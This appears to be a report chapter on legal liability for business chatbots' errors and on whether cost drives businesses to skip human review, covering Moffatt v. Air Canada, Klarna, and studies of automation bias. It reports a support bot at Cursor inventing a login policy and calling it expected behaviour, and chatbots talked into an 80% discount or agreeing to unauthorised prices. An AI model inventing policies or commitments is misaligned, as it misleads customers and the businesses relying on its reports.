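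A small shop can often read all of its chatbot's conversations. If 30 customers use the chatbot overnight and each conversation takes a minute to read, the owner needs half an hour the next morning. By then, a customer may already have bought a non-refundable ticket because of a wrong answer. But if the chatbot has only promised something, such as a discount on goods that the shop hasn't sent, the owner can still try to refuse. The best-known ruling on chatbots concerns a customer who had already paid.

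### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. In an answer quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot said that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel.

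Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the first day, and an employee had said the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it later. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

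Moffatt took the dispute, without a lawyer, to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they reasonably rely on to their cost. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
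3. Air Canada gave it negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt suffered a loss as a result.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot's answer was inaccurate because it contradicted the airline's policy, and Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline couldn't explain why customers should trust its bereavement page over its chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another, so Rivers found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable. He also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute knowing that meant paying full price.

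Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The award seems to be C$20 too low, because the decision contains two C$10 addition errors in the fares and taxes it lists. The economist Joshua Gans thought the total was far too small for the trouble involved.

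### What the ruling leaves open

The decision does not establish whether the chatbot used generative AI, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Gans notes that ChatGPT came out that same month and attributes the error to ordinary poor coding. Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer who wrote a textbook on internet and e-commerce law, cites a Canadian Bar Association article saying that the chatbot's developers had not used AI. If so, a person probably wrote the wrong answer and the chatbot repeated it. Air Canada could then have had someone check every possible answer before customers saw it, which a business can't do with a generative chatbot because it composes a new answer each time.

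The ruling also carries little weight as a precedent. Courts may find Rivers's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The tribunal exists to settle small disputes quickly and informally, and it can accept evidence that a court would exclude. Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone. Air Canada, represented by an employee, also defended itself badly, relying on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy.

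Sookman mainly criticizes the decision for hardly explaining why Air Canada was negligent. A wrong answer doesn't prove carelessness, and he thinks the airline might have had a defence if it had shown how it trained and tested the chatbot. A small shop that switched on a ready-made chatbot and never tested it would have nothing to show, while one that reads its transcripts every morning and corrects the mistakes would have at least some evidence of care.

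Courts held businesses responsible for what their computers did long before businesses used chatbots. Sookman cites a 1972 case in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. He also quotes a British Columbia judge who wrote, "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." A court would therefore probably side with a customer whom a generative chatbot gave a believable but wrong answer about refunds, at least if the business had done little to test the chatbot.

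### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. Some contacted customer support and received an email from "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam was an AI bot and the policy did not exist. The invented policy limited each customer to one device, according to a New York Times excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and said the company was looking into a bug that logged people out. By then, users were reporting that they had cancelled their subscriptions.

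A customer who cancelled because of the false rule probably lost only some time, so they would have little to claim for under the *Moffatt* test. Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, bore most of the damage through lost subscriptions (R in the earlier formula). It also found out quickly, because the people it misled were its own paying customers, who discussed the rule on public forums within days. The people Tasmania Tours misled mostly complained to a hotel.

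These customers had written to support and were answered by email, so an employee could have approved each reply, or at least each one that mentioned company policy, without keeping anyone waiting in a live chat. Suppose that approving a reply takes three minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, or $1.50, and that a lost subscriber costs the company $240 a year. Approval would save money if more than one unchecked reply in 160 drove away a subscriber. Anysphere could have afforded it. Its annual revenue had reached $100 million, and it was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of nearly $10 billion.

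### An 80% discount

The owner of a small British business, who had more to lose from a single conversation, wrote anonymously on Reddit in February 2026 that a customer had got the shop's chatbot to offer an 80% discount. The post is the only evidence for the story, and nobody has published the customer's side.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a chatbot that answered a business's customers between 6pm and 9am, when the owner wasn't around. The owner said it had worked without trouble for more than six months. Then a customer spent about an hour with it, moving from mathematics to percentages to discounts on an imaginary order. The chatbot offered 25% off and eventually 80%, along with a discount code. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer placed an order for more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled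 the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code wasn't valid.

If £8,000 was the full price, the discount was worth £6,400. A claim for negligent misrepresentation would probably not recover that money, because damages aim to put customers in the position they would have been in if nobody had misled them, and this customer got the deposit back. To get the £6,400, the customer would have to show that the shop had made a contract at the lower price.

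Whether a business is bound depends partly on whether its chatbot had authority to make commitments for it. An employee's actual authority covers what the employer has allowed them to do. Their apparent authority covers what the employer has led other people to reasonably believe they may do. If a hotel puts someone behind its reception desk, guests can normally rely on the room rate that person quotes, even if the manager has privately told the receptionist not to quote rates. A stranger in the lobby who claims to be the receptionist can't bind the hotel, because the hotel didn't create that impression.

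A chatbot doesn't fit the ordinary legal idea of an agent because it is not a person. Hinojosa argues that courts can apply apparent authority without recognising AI as a legal person. The business gives the chatbot its branding and an official customer-service role, and customers can't see its instructions.

A chatbot that answers customers' questions doesn't necessarily appear to have the power to cut prices by 80%, though. Most shoppers would expect a human assistant to ask a manager first. The customer could reply that some sellers let chatbots haggle. *To get a discount from this mattress company* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes one such chatbot, Nibble. A shopper could therefore reasonably believe a chatbot that offered 10% off, particularly if the discount code worked at the checkout.

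The owner could also rely on the law of mistake. Contract law usually holds people to what they appear to have agreed, even if they privately got something wrong. But a buyer who knows that the seller got the price wrong can't enforce the deal. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when it meant per piece, which cut the price to about a third. The trade normally priced skins by the piece, and the two sides had negotiated on that basis. The judge refused to enforce the deal, concluding that the buyer must have noticed the error. Legal systems differ on whether it is enough that the buyer should have known about the mistake.

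This doctrine fits chatbots a little awkwardly, because the hare-skin seller wrote down the wrong price, while the shop owner was not thinking about any price when the chatbot made its offer. A court would probably ask whether the customer knew that the owner would never have agreed to the discount. The hour of coaxing suggests that the customer did know, as does placing the order after the system had rejected the code. The customer's best reply is that shops do advertise 80% off in clearance sales. If the owner's account is accurate, the owner probably had the better case, but a customer who asked one honest question and received a modest discount might well win.

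There may not have been a contract. In English law, a customer's online order is usually only an offer to buy, which the shop accepts by confirming it or sending the goods. Many shops write this into their terms so that they can cancel orders placed at the wrong price. It isn't clear what this shop's terms were, or whether taking the deposit counted as acceptance.

### The BMW dealer's buyback offer

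Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director in Canada, had a stronger case, because he hadn't tried to trick anyone. He wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto, where it was waiting for a major repair. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) summarises a CBC News report on the case. "Quinn" asked Giacomelli about the car by text, then offered him C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. When Giacomelli asked for C$28,000, Quinn answered that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in that afternoon to finish the deal, according to The Autopian.

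Moments later, a salesperson phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was a mistake, and that the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. The sales manager later said that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the purchase price. The dealership restored the original offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted.

No court had to decide whether the two sides had a contract. A counteroffer generally ends the offer it responds to, so the dealership could have argued that Giacomelli had nothing left to accept when the salesperson called. Giacomelli could have argued that Quinn had accepted his price of C$28,000. A lawyer CBC consulted thought it was reasonable to believe they had an agreement, because Quinn had set up the meeting.

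The dealership would also have found it harder than the British shop to argue that Giacomelli must have spotted the mistake. Quinn's offer was about 36% above the dealership's own figure, but private sellers often don't know what a dealer will pay. Quinn had also described the deal as leaving "no money owing, and no cash back", which sounds like a dealer agreeing to clear a customer's debt and could explain why the offer matched the loan to the cent.

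An employee caught the error almost at once, but only after Quinn had sent the offer. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) reports that only employees will now present buyback offers, and that the dealership will tell customers when they are dealing with AI. If a manager who earns C$60 an hour takes ten minutes to approve an offer before it goes out, each approval costs C$10. By Deming's rule, checking every offer saves money if more than one unchecked offer in 700 would cost the dealership C$7,000.

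Todd Phillips, the editor of Canadian Auto Dealer, recommends a similar division of work in the magazine's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). Phillips would let AI answer routine questions and book appointments with little oversight, but would require human approval before it makes a binding offer or changes a contract. Phillips also reminds dealers that their own managers have often overpaid for used cars. Human reviewers will therefore miss some bad valuations, though a manager who knows used cars is unlikely to confuse a loan balance with a price.

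### Should businesses have to keep a chatbot's promises?

Hinojosa thinks a business should be bound by what its chatbot tells customers. The business chooses to use the chatbot, sets its instructions and can monitor it, while customers can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. If businesses could disown their chatbots' promises, they could save money on staff and leave customers to pay for the errors. In the earlier formula, liability raises q, the chance that the business has to pay for an error, and so gives it more reason to check.

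One objection is that businesses would delay using AI or overspend on compliance. Hinojosa replies that businesses are already responsible for junior employees and automated checkouts. That is a good answer for an airline but a weaker one for a sole trader. A large retailer can spread a £6,400 loss over thousands of orders, while the same loss could wipe out months of a small shop's profit. If courts enforced every promise extracted from a chatbot, people would have a reason to look for chatbots that are easy to manipulate. Some owners would switch theirs off at night, and ordinary customers would have to wait until morning for an answer.

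The existing rules already partly separate these situations, because they protect reasonable customers but not people who know an offer is wrong. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the answer about bereavement fares, whereas the customer with the discount code had several warnings. Businesses therefore have to pay for believable errors, which are also the ones an owner skimming transcripts is most likely to miss.

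Disclaimers are harder to judge. Sookman notes that terms of service commonly disclaim liability for hallucinations. Hinojosa would not let businesses rely on such boilerplate, because it undermines the trust that an official chatbot invites. A general warning that answers may be wrong doesn't help a customer decide which answers to check. A notice beside the chat window saying that the assistant can't agree prices or refunds is more useful, because it tells customers about the limit before they rely on a promise. The British shop could have added one for free. Such a notice also makes a later claim of apparent authority much weaker, although consumer law may limit its effect.

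### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has far more conversations to supervise. In early 2024, it introduced a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and people resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

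Reading all those conversations at a minute each would have taken about 38,000 hours, or the full-time work of 240 people for a month. That is about a third of the labour the assistant was supposed to save. Reading a random sample of 1,000 would take only 17 hours. If an error affected one conversation in 500, the sample would have about an 86% chance of including it at least once. An error that common would reach 4,600 customers a month.

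Klarna's assistant seems to have kept to a narrow role. Fortune (2025) reports that the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it and found that it repeated the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. Orosz was unimpressed but praised its lack of hallucinations. The head of a security company told Goldman that complaints about hallucinations had made Klarna change course. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gives a different reason in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality fell as a result.

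In May 2025 Siemiatkowski announced a recruitment drive so that customers could always speak to a person, as Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) reports. The drive began with two freelance agents who worked remotely and chose their own hours. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Siemiatkowski hoped freelancers like these would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outsourcing. Klarna had therefore never handed all its support to AI, and it did not plan to give AI up. A spokesperson told Fortune that "we’re very much still AI-first".

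By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). Yet the company spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst, said Klarna had pursued savings without thinking about the long-term effect on customers, and wondered how far it had tried to make the savings look good for its stock-market listing that September.

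Klarna (2026) reported spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, 14% more than a year before, while the value of purchases through Klarna rose 18% and revenue rose 27%. Because these costs grew more slowly than the business, the increase is still consistent with AI saving money. The figures don't show how much it saved, since the category covers more than answering customers, and nobody outside the company knows what Klarna would have spent without the assistant.

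Klarna is giving AI more to do. Its press release *From returns to restaurant bookings* (17 November 2026) announced a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that can choose a product and buy it for the customer.

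## How much of this is caused by cost?

Cost can lead operators to drop human review whether or not they can afford to keep it. Klarna had plenty of money and used AI to spend less on customer service. Tasmania Tours said it didn't have the staff to write its own posts. Both companies were trying to save money, but only Tasmania Tours could plausibly say it had no choice.

In both situations, cost is the cause only if the operator would have checked with more money or a cheaper check. Saving money by skipping a check doesn't prove that cost was the reason. For example, a lawyer who believes ChatGPT is a search engine sees no need to look up the cases it supplies, and might not look them up even if doing so were free.

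### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that cost pressure removes human review would be a check that disappeared soon after a budget cut. For example, a newspaper might lay off the editor who verified every supplement it bought, then print an unchecked supplement two months later. The Chicago Sun-Times doesn't fit this pattern despite its buyouts, because it hadn't reviewed inserts from King Features before them either. None of the cases from events, publishing, law or customer service clearly shows a working check that ended when its funding was cut.

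Operators sometimes say they skipped review because of cost. Their statements are useful evidence, but an owner who blames a small budget will probably get more sympathy than one who admits to forgetting. The owner may also be explaining a different decision. Scott Hennessey said Tasmania Tours lacked the "horsepower" to write enough, which explains why it hired a marketing firm, but the article went up unread because he was abroad.

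Researchers could also compare similar firms under different financial pressure. The cases offer no such comparison, but one newsroom suggests that financial pressure can lead a business to use AI without ending human review. The editor of Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer said the newsroom lacked the resources to work any other way, but by his account people still check every AI-drafted story.

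### Are small law firms over-represented?

The most detailed figures on firm size come from law. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn started with the American cases involving lawyers or paralegals in Charlotin's database on 9 October 2025. She removed a duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve people without lawyers, leaving 114 cases with court orders dating from June 2023 to October 2025. She read the orders to find out who had filed the suspect citations, then looked up how many lawyers each firm had.

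Some cases involved more than one firm, so the 114 cases produced 129 entries for firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were solo practices, 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, 11 were larger firms and 2 were government offices. Solo and small practices made up 90% of the entries. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, but mistaking a firm of three for a solo practice wouldn't change the 90% figure.

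The 90% means little by itself, because nearly all American law firms are small. Above the Law (2015), citing American Bar Association data, reported that 95% of American firms had 20 lawyers or fewer. Excluding government offices, 91% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's cases had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms therefore made up about the same share of the firms in these cases as of American firms overall, or slightly less.

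But a firm with 1,000 lawyers has far more chances to file a bad brief than someone who works alone, so it is fairer to look at the share of lawyers who work in firms of each size. NORC's *Massachusetts Lawyer Census* gives firm sizes for Massachusetts in 2020–21, though it also counts lawyers in organisations that aren't law firms. For California lawyers in private practice, the shares can be calculated from figures in the State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3*.

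| | Solo | 2 to 100 lawyers | More than 100 lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in Pfefferkorn's cases, without government | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| Lawyers in Massachusetts | 27% | 52% | 21% |
| Lawyers in private practice in California | 36% | 44% | 20% |

If Pfefferkorn's cases had matched the figures for either California or Massachusetts, about 25 of the 127 firms would have had more than 100 lawyers. Only seven did, which is too few to be explained by chance. Relative to their numbers, solo lawyers appeared about five times as often as lawyers in these large firms based on the California figures, and about seven times as often based on the Massachusetts figures.

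That comparison may still exaggerate the difference, because courts catch fake citations in briefs, and lawyers in large firms probably file fewer briefs each. Many of them work on contracts or mergers and never go to court, and those who do often work in teams. If lawyers in large firms are half as likely to litigate as solo lawyers, and each of their briefs takes three times as many lawyers, then each of them would account for a sixth as many briefs, and the gap would nearly disappear. These numbers are guesses, and a proper test would need the number of briefs that firms of each size file.

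The side the lawyers represented may be more revealing. Pfefferkorn attributed 64 of the cases to the plaintiff's lawyers and 35 to the defendant's, while 15 fit neither description. Most lawsuits with lawyers have them on both sides, so the first two numbers should be similar if both sides use AI equally and check it equally well.

Cost could explain the difference, because lawyers on the two sides are often paid differently. Lawyers who sue on behalf of individuals often get paid only if they win, so another hour of checking may bring in nothing. Defence lawyers more often charge by the hour, and the client or an insurer pays for the time. But plaintiffs' lawyers are also more likely to work alone or in small firms, so the cause could be a lack of colleagues rather than how they are paid.

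Small practices lack more than money. The State Bar of California's *2024 Legal Market Landscape Report* (2024) says that lawyers who serve individuals lack the capital to build high-volume practices that make good use of technology, as well as business knowledge and management skills. A grant would help with the lack of capital, but the lawyer might still not set up a routine for checking citations.

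### Other explanations

Misplaced trust explains many of the legal cases at least as well as cost does. In *Mata*, the lawyers could have looked up the cases for free. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those 34, while tools from the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis were mentioned nine times in total. A lawyer who subscribes to one of these databases can usually open a cited decision in a few clicks, so lack of access is a poor excuse. Paying for a specialist tool may even make a lawyer less inclined to check its output.

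Some people don't know that AI systems make things up. Pfefferkorn writes that in many of the cases the lawyer hadn't understood that the tools could be wrong. That explanation gets weaker as publicity grows, and it never applied to everyone. Marco Buscaglia, who wrote the fake reading list, said he normally checked AI material, and Hennessey knew that his company's AI posts were sometimes completely wrong.

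Haste and personal crises are harder to separate from cost. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, health problems and caring for relatives as pressures on lawyers, all of which existed long before AI. A lawyer in a large firm who has a sick parent can ask a colleague to finish the brief, but a sole practitioner has to pay somebody, ask the court for more time or do it late at night. Money doesn't cause the illness, but it affects whether the illness leads to an unchecked filing. Haste and cost are also hard to separate in the case of Buscaglia, who was working at night after a day job, in a trade where he had seen very low rates. But well-paid people also miss things when a deadline is close.

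A business with one reviewer has no check when that person is away, as at Tasmania Tours. But a second person handled the text in *Mata*, in *LNU v. Blanche*, and at King Features, and several editors worked on Steven Rosenbaum's book. These later readers trusted the first person or read for style, so paying for another reader might not have helped.

If the organisers in Glasgow or Cornwall meant to deceive customers, which isn't certain, even a free reviewer would have made no difference. At the Mississippi Free Press, the deception came from an outsider, and whether cost played a part depends on whether the outlet could have afforded to check who its columnist was.

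Large organisations also fail to check, so a lack of money can't be the only cause. Pfefferkorn's sample included K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. Fortune (2025) reports that a judge struck out testimony by a data scientist at Anthropic because it contained a hallucination from the company's own software. In *Fivehouse* (2026), a lawyer for the federal government cited a page that didn't exist. All of these employers could afford to have someone look up a citation. They may still have skipped the check to save money, since a large firm also pays for every hour its lawyers spend and clients may object to the bill.

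### The cases compared

The table below separates the decision to use AI or bought-in material from the decision not to check it. "Stated" means that the operator gave money or a lack of staff as a reason. "Inferred" means that nobody gave such a reason, but the operator's known budget, staffing or workload makes it plausible. The Heat Index supplement has two rows because the freelancer and the newspaper made separate decisions.

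| Case | Cost as a reason for using AI or bought-in material | Cost as a reason for not checking | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willy's Chocolate Experience | Inferred | No evidence | Exaggeration or bad planning |
| Tasmania Tours | Stated | Inferred | Only reviewer was abroad |
| Kernow Christmas Market | Inferred | No evidence | Exaggeration or bad planning |
| Heat Index: freelancer | Inferred | Inferred | Carelessness |
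| Heat Index: Sun-Times | Stated | Stated | Trust in King Features |
| Inception Point AI | Inferred | Inferred | Belief that most topics were low-risk |
| Mississippi Free Press | Not applicable | Inferred | Deception by a contributor |
| *The Future of Truth* | No evidence | No evidence | Trust in the tool |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Inferred | No evidence | Trust in the tool and a colleague |
| *LNU v. Blanche* | No evidence | Inferred | Trust in staff and an AI ban |
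| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | No evidence | No evidence | Client probably wrote the briefs |
| *Ayinde v. Haringey* | No evidence | Inferred | Inexperience |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear |
| Air Canada | No evidence | No evidence | Poor testing |
| Cursor | No evidence | No evidence | Trust in the tool |
| British shop's 80% discount | Inferred | Inferred | Manipulation by the customer |
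| BMW Toronto | No evidence | No evidence | An employee's miscommunication |
| Klarna | Stated | No evidence | Narrow role for the assistant |

In some cases, the inference that cost caused the lack of review is weak. Haringey Law Centre gives free legal help, so it is probably short of staff, but that doesn't show why nobody looked up the five cases. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the firm had unlicensed graduates write its legal arguments, presumably because they cost less than licensed lawyers. The lawyers who signed the briefs could still have checked whether the cases existed.

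Three operators gave money or a lack of staff as a reason for using AI or buying outside material, but only one, the owner of the Sun-Times, gave it as a reason for not checking. Melissa Bell's remark about not sacrificing revenue applies to both buying the inserts and not checking them, because she approved them without investigating. But she was talking about income from the inserts, not the cost of an editor's time.

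Cost may still have mattered, even though the missing check looks quick in hindsight. A phone call to the Weldborough Hotel would have taken about a minute, but nobody at Tasmania Tours knew which attraction was imaginary. To catch it reliably, Hennessey would have had to confirm every place in every post. At three posts a week, seven places per post and five minutes per place, that would take an hour and three-quarters every week. A small tour company would notice the lost time, though it could probably manage.

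### Surveys of checking

If lack of money were the main cause, surveys should find that the smallest firms check least. DSIT's 2025 study found no such pattern, but it left out firms with fewer than five employees, where the link might be strongest.

Some companies are also removing people from decisions about software. *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), an August summary by the consultancy Renascence, describes a July survey of 108 companies. The technology news site VentureBeat ran the original survey, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, as part of its own research series. VentureBeat's longer report on the June round lists no outside sponsor.

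The survey asked whether companies would let an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) change live software without human approval if it passed automated tests. In July, 49% of the companies said that an AI feature had passed their tests and then caused a problem that customers could see. VentureBeat found that these companies were more likely to be removing human approval, and concluded that failures speed up the move to autonomy. A survey taken at one time can't establish that, because companies that use agents heavily will tend to have more failures and more automation, even if neither causes the other.

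The trend had also reversed by the time Renascence's summary appeared. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 75% of companies with agents allowed some unreviewed changes or were building towards it in July, but only 56% did in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. More of the August respondents made the final decisions on buying AI, but the fall was just as clear among those decision-makers alone. The two rounds surveyed different groups of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, so companies in general may not have changed their minds so quickly.

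VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* compared companies by size in June. Of those with at least 2,500 employees, 70% allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, compared with 64% of smaller ones. With only 57 companies in the first group and 100 in the second, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the smaller companies were giving up review faster. All of them had at least 100 employees, so the comparison doesn't cover a tour company with five.

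Plumb reported that human review was the most common answer, at 30%, to which spending on AI reliability would grow most over the next year. These companies were not simply cutting their spending on people. A company can drop approval for minor software changes and hire more reviewers for riskier work.

Other surveys asked what AI is allowed to do. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology professionals. Most of their organisations still limited what agents could do alone. Both results can be true, since a company may let an agent sort emails but not send them. Neither result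 shows how much AI output somebody reads before it takes effect, or why the rest goes unread.

### Unchecked work that caused no trouble

Lists of AI incidents include unchecked work only if it went wrong and somebody noticed. A walking-tour company that published 500 posts without checking them would not appear on these lists if the posts had no serious mistakes or if nobody reported the mistakes.

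This makes it risky to infer causes from the lists. Suppose 1,000 struggling firms and 1,000 comfortable ones each leave half of their AI output unchecked, but the struggling firms use AI twice as much. With the same error rate and the same chance of discovery, the struggling firms would have twice as many recorded incidents. A reader might conclude that financial trouble makes firms check less, even though both groups checked the same share of their AI output.

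Court filings give an idea of how much AI text the lists leave out. The Decoder describes researchers who ran the Pangram detector on 1,600 random federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged one of 800 from before 2023, but 18% of those from early 2026. If federal courts receive 50,000 complaints a year like the ones in the sample, about 9,000 would contain AI text. Charlotin's database had 1,492 American entries in October 2026, covering more than three years and every type of filing. Many of the 9,000 would be harmless, because somebody had checked them or they cited no cases. It also isn't clear whether the sample included complaints written by lawyers.

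Firms that look harder for errors tend to find more of them. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, which sells communications software. It found that 74% of their companies had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing AI agent, and the figure was 81% among those with the most developed rules for managing AI. Those companies probably noticed problems that others missed, though their agents may have been worse. Likewise, a small operator could have no recorded errors because nobody checked for them.

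A random sample, like the one Russell and colleagues drew from newspapers, avoids this problem, but an outsider can't see who read an article before it went online. To measure the effect of cost, researchers would need a random sample of drafts from firms with different budgets, and records of who opened each draft, what they compared it with and how long they spent on it.

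## Would a reviewer have caught the errors, and are there cheaper checks?

Records of who opened each draft still wouldn't show whether that person could have found the errors. The example of the lawyer with 20 citations assumed that a careful check catches 90% of serious mistakes. If it caught only 30%, about as few as doctors caught in a recent experiment, the $500 check would prevent just $300 in expected losses even for a lawyer with plenty of assets, so skipping it would be cheaper.

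### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may overlook signs of an error or assume that the machine's judgement is better than their own. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the software's design and whether anyone holds the reviewer to account.

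Attention also falls when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people miss a signal more often as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. A guide who has read 50 correct posts about beaches will probably read the 51st less carefully. A regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

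Better AI can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose that 8% of a company's drafts contain a serious error and its reviewer catches 90% of them, so 0.8% of the published posts are bad. If the error rate falls to 2% but the reviewer gets bored and catches only half, 1% of the posts are bad.

### What happened when people checked AI output

The experiment closest to a small firm's work involved 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, which Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Each doctor received 18 invented patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

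Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, a catch rate of only 25% to 35%. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word, so some doctors must have edited a draft and left the error in. Medical Economics adds that all but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. This was a small simulation with only four errors, and a doctor may take more care with a real patient. But the doctors missed these errors even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

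A much larger experiment found that reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Beside each table was a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and the workers had to decide whether it was right. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors when they had to apply the rules about which emissions count.

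A bonus for the most accurate workers made no real difference, but it was only £0.75. When workers were asked to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, they rejected fewer, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. In many approval systems, too, approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means writing an explanation or finding the right answer. A firm that wants its reviewers to object could let them reject a draft with one click as well.

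Dissanayake and colleagues also had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code failed a visible test, and sometimes it passed every test but contained a defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even though they felt confident that they had checked properly. Blog posts have no such tests, so all their errors are like the hidden defects.

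*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then after seeing an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The wrong switches made up about 7% of all assessments with or without time pressure, but experts who followed bad advice ended up further from the truth when they were under time pressure.

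This 7% isn't directly comparable with the doctors' results because it includes all the cases in which the AI was right. The experts had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, whereas someone who reviews an AI draft usually hasn't. People who decide first may even be too reluctant to change their answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task, and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

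Expertise also seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies with the strongest bias used online workers who had no stake in the result and earned more by hurrying. Biro's doctors are an exception, since answering patients is part of their job.

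Review can work very well when the reviewer knows the facts independently. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what the patient said. In simulations, editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes. Omissions were harder to catch than mistakes, because nothing on the page signals them.

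A small firm can copy part of this arrangement. The tour company's assistant could write down the driving times, prices and lifeguard hours before asking for a draft, then check the draft against the list. The owner could also occasionally plant a mistake in a draft to see whether the reviewer finds it, making sure to remove it before publication.

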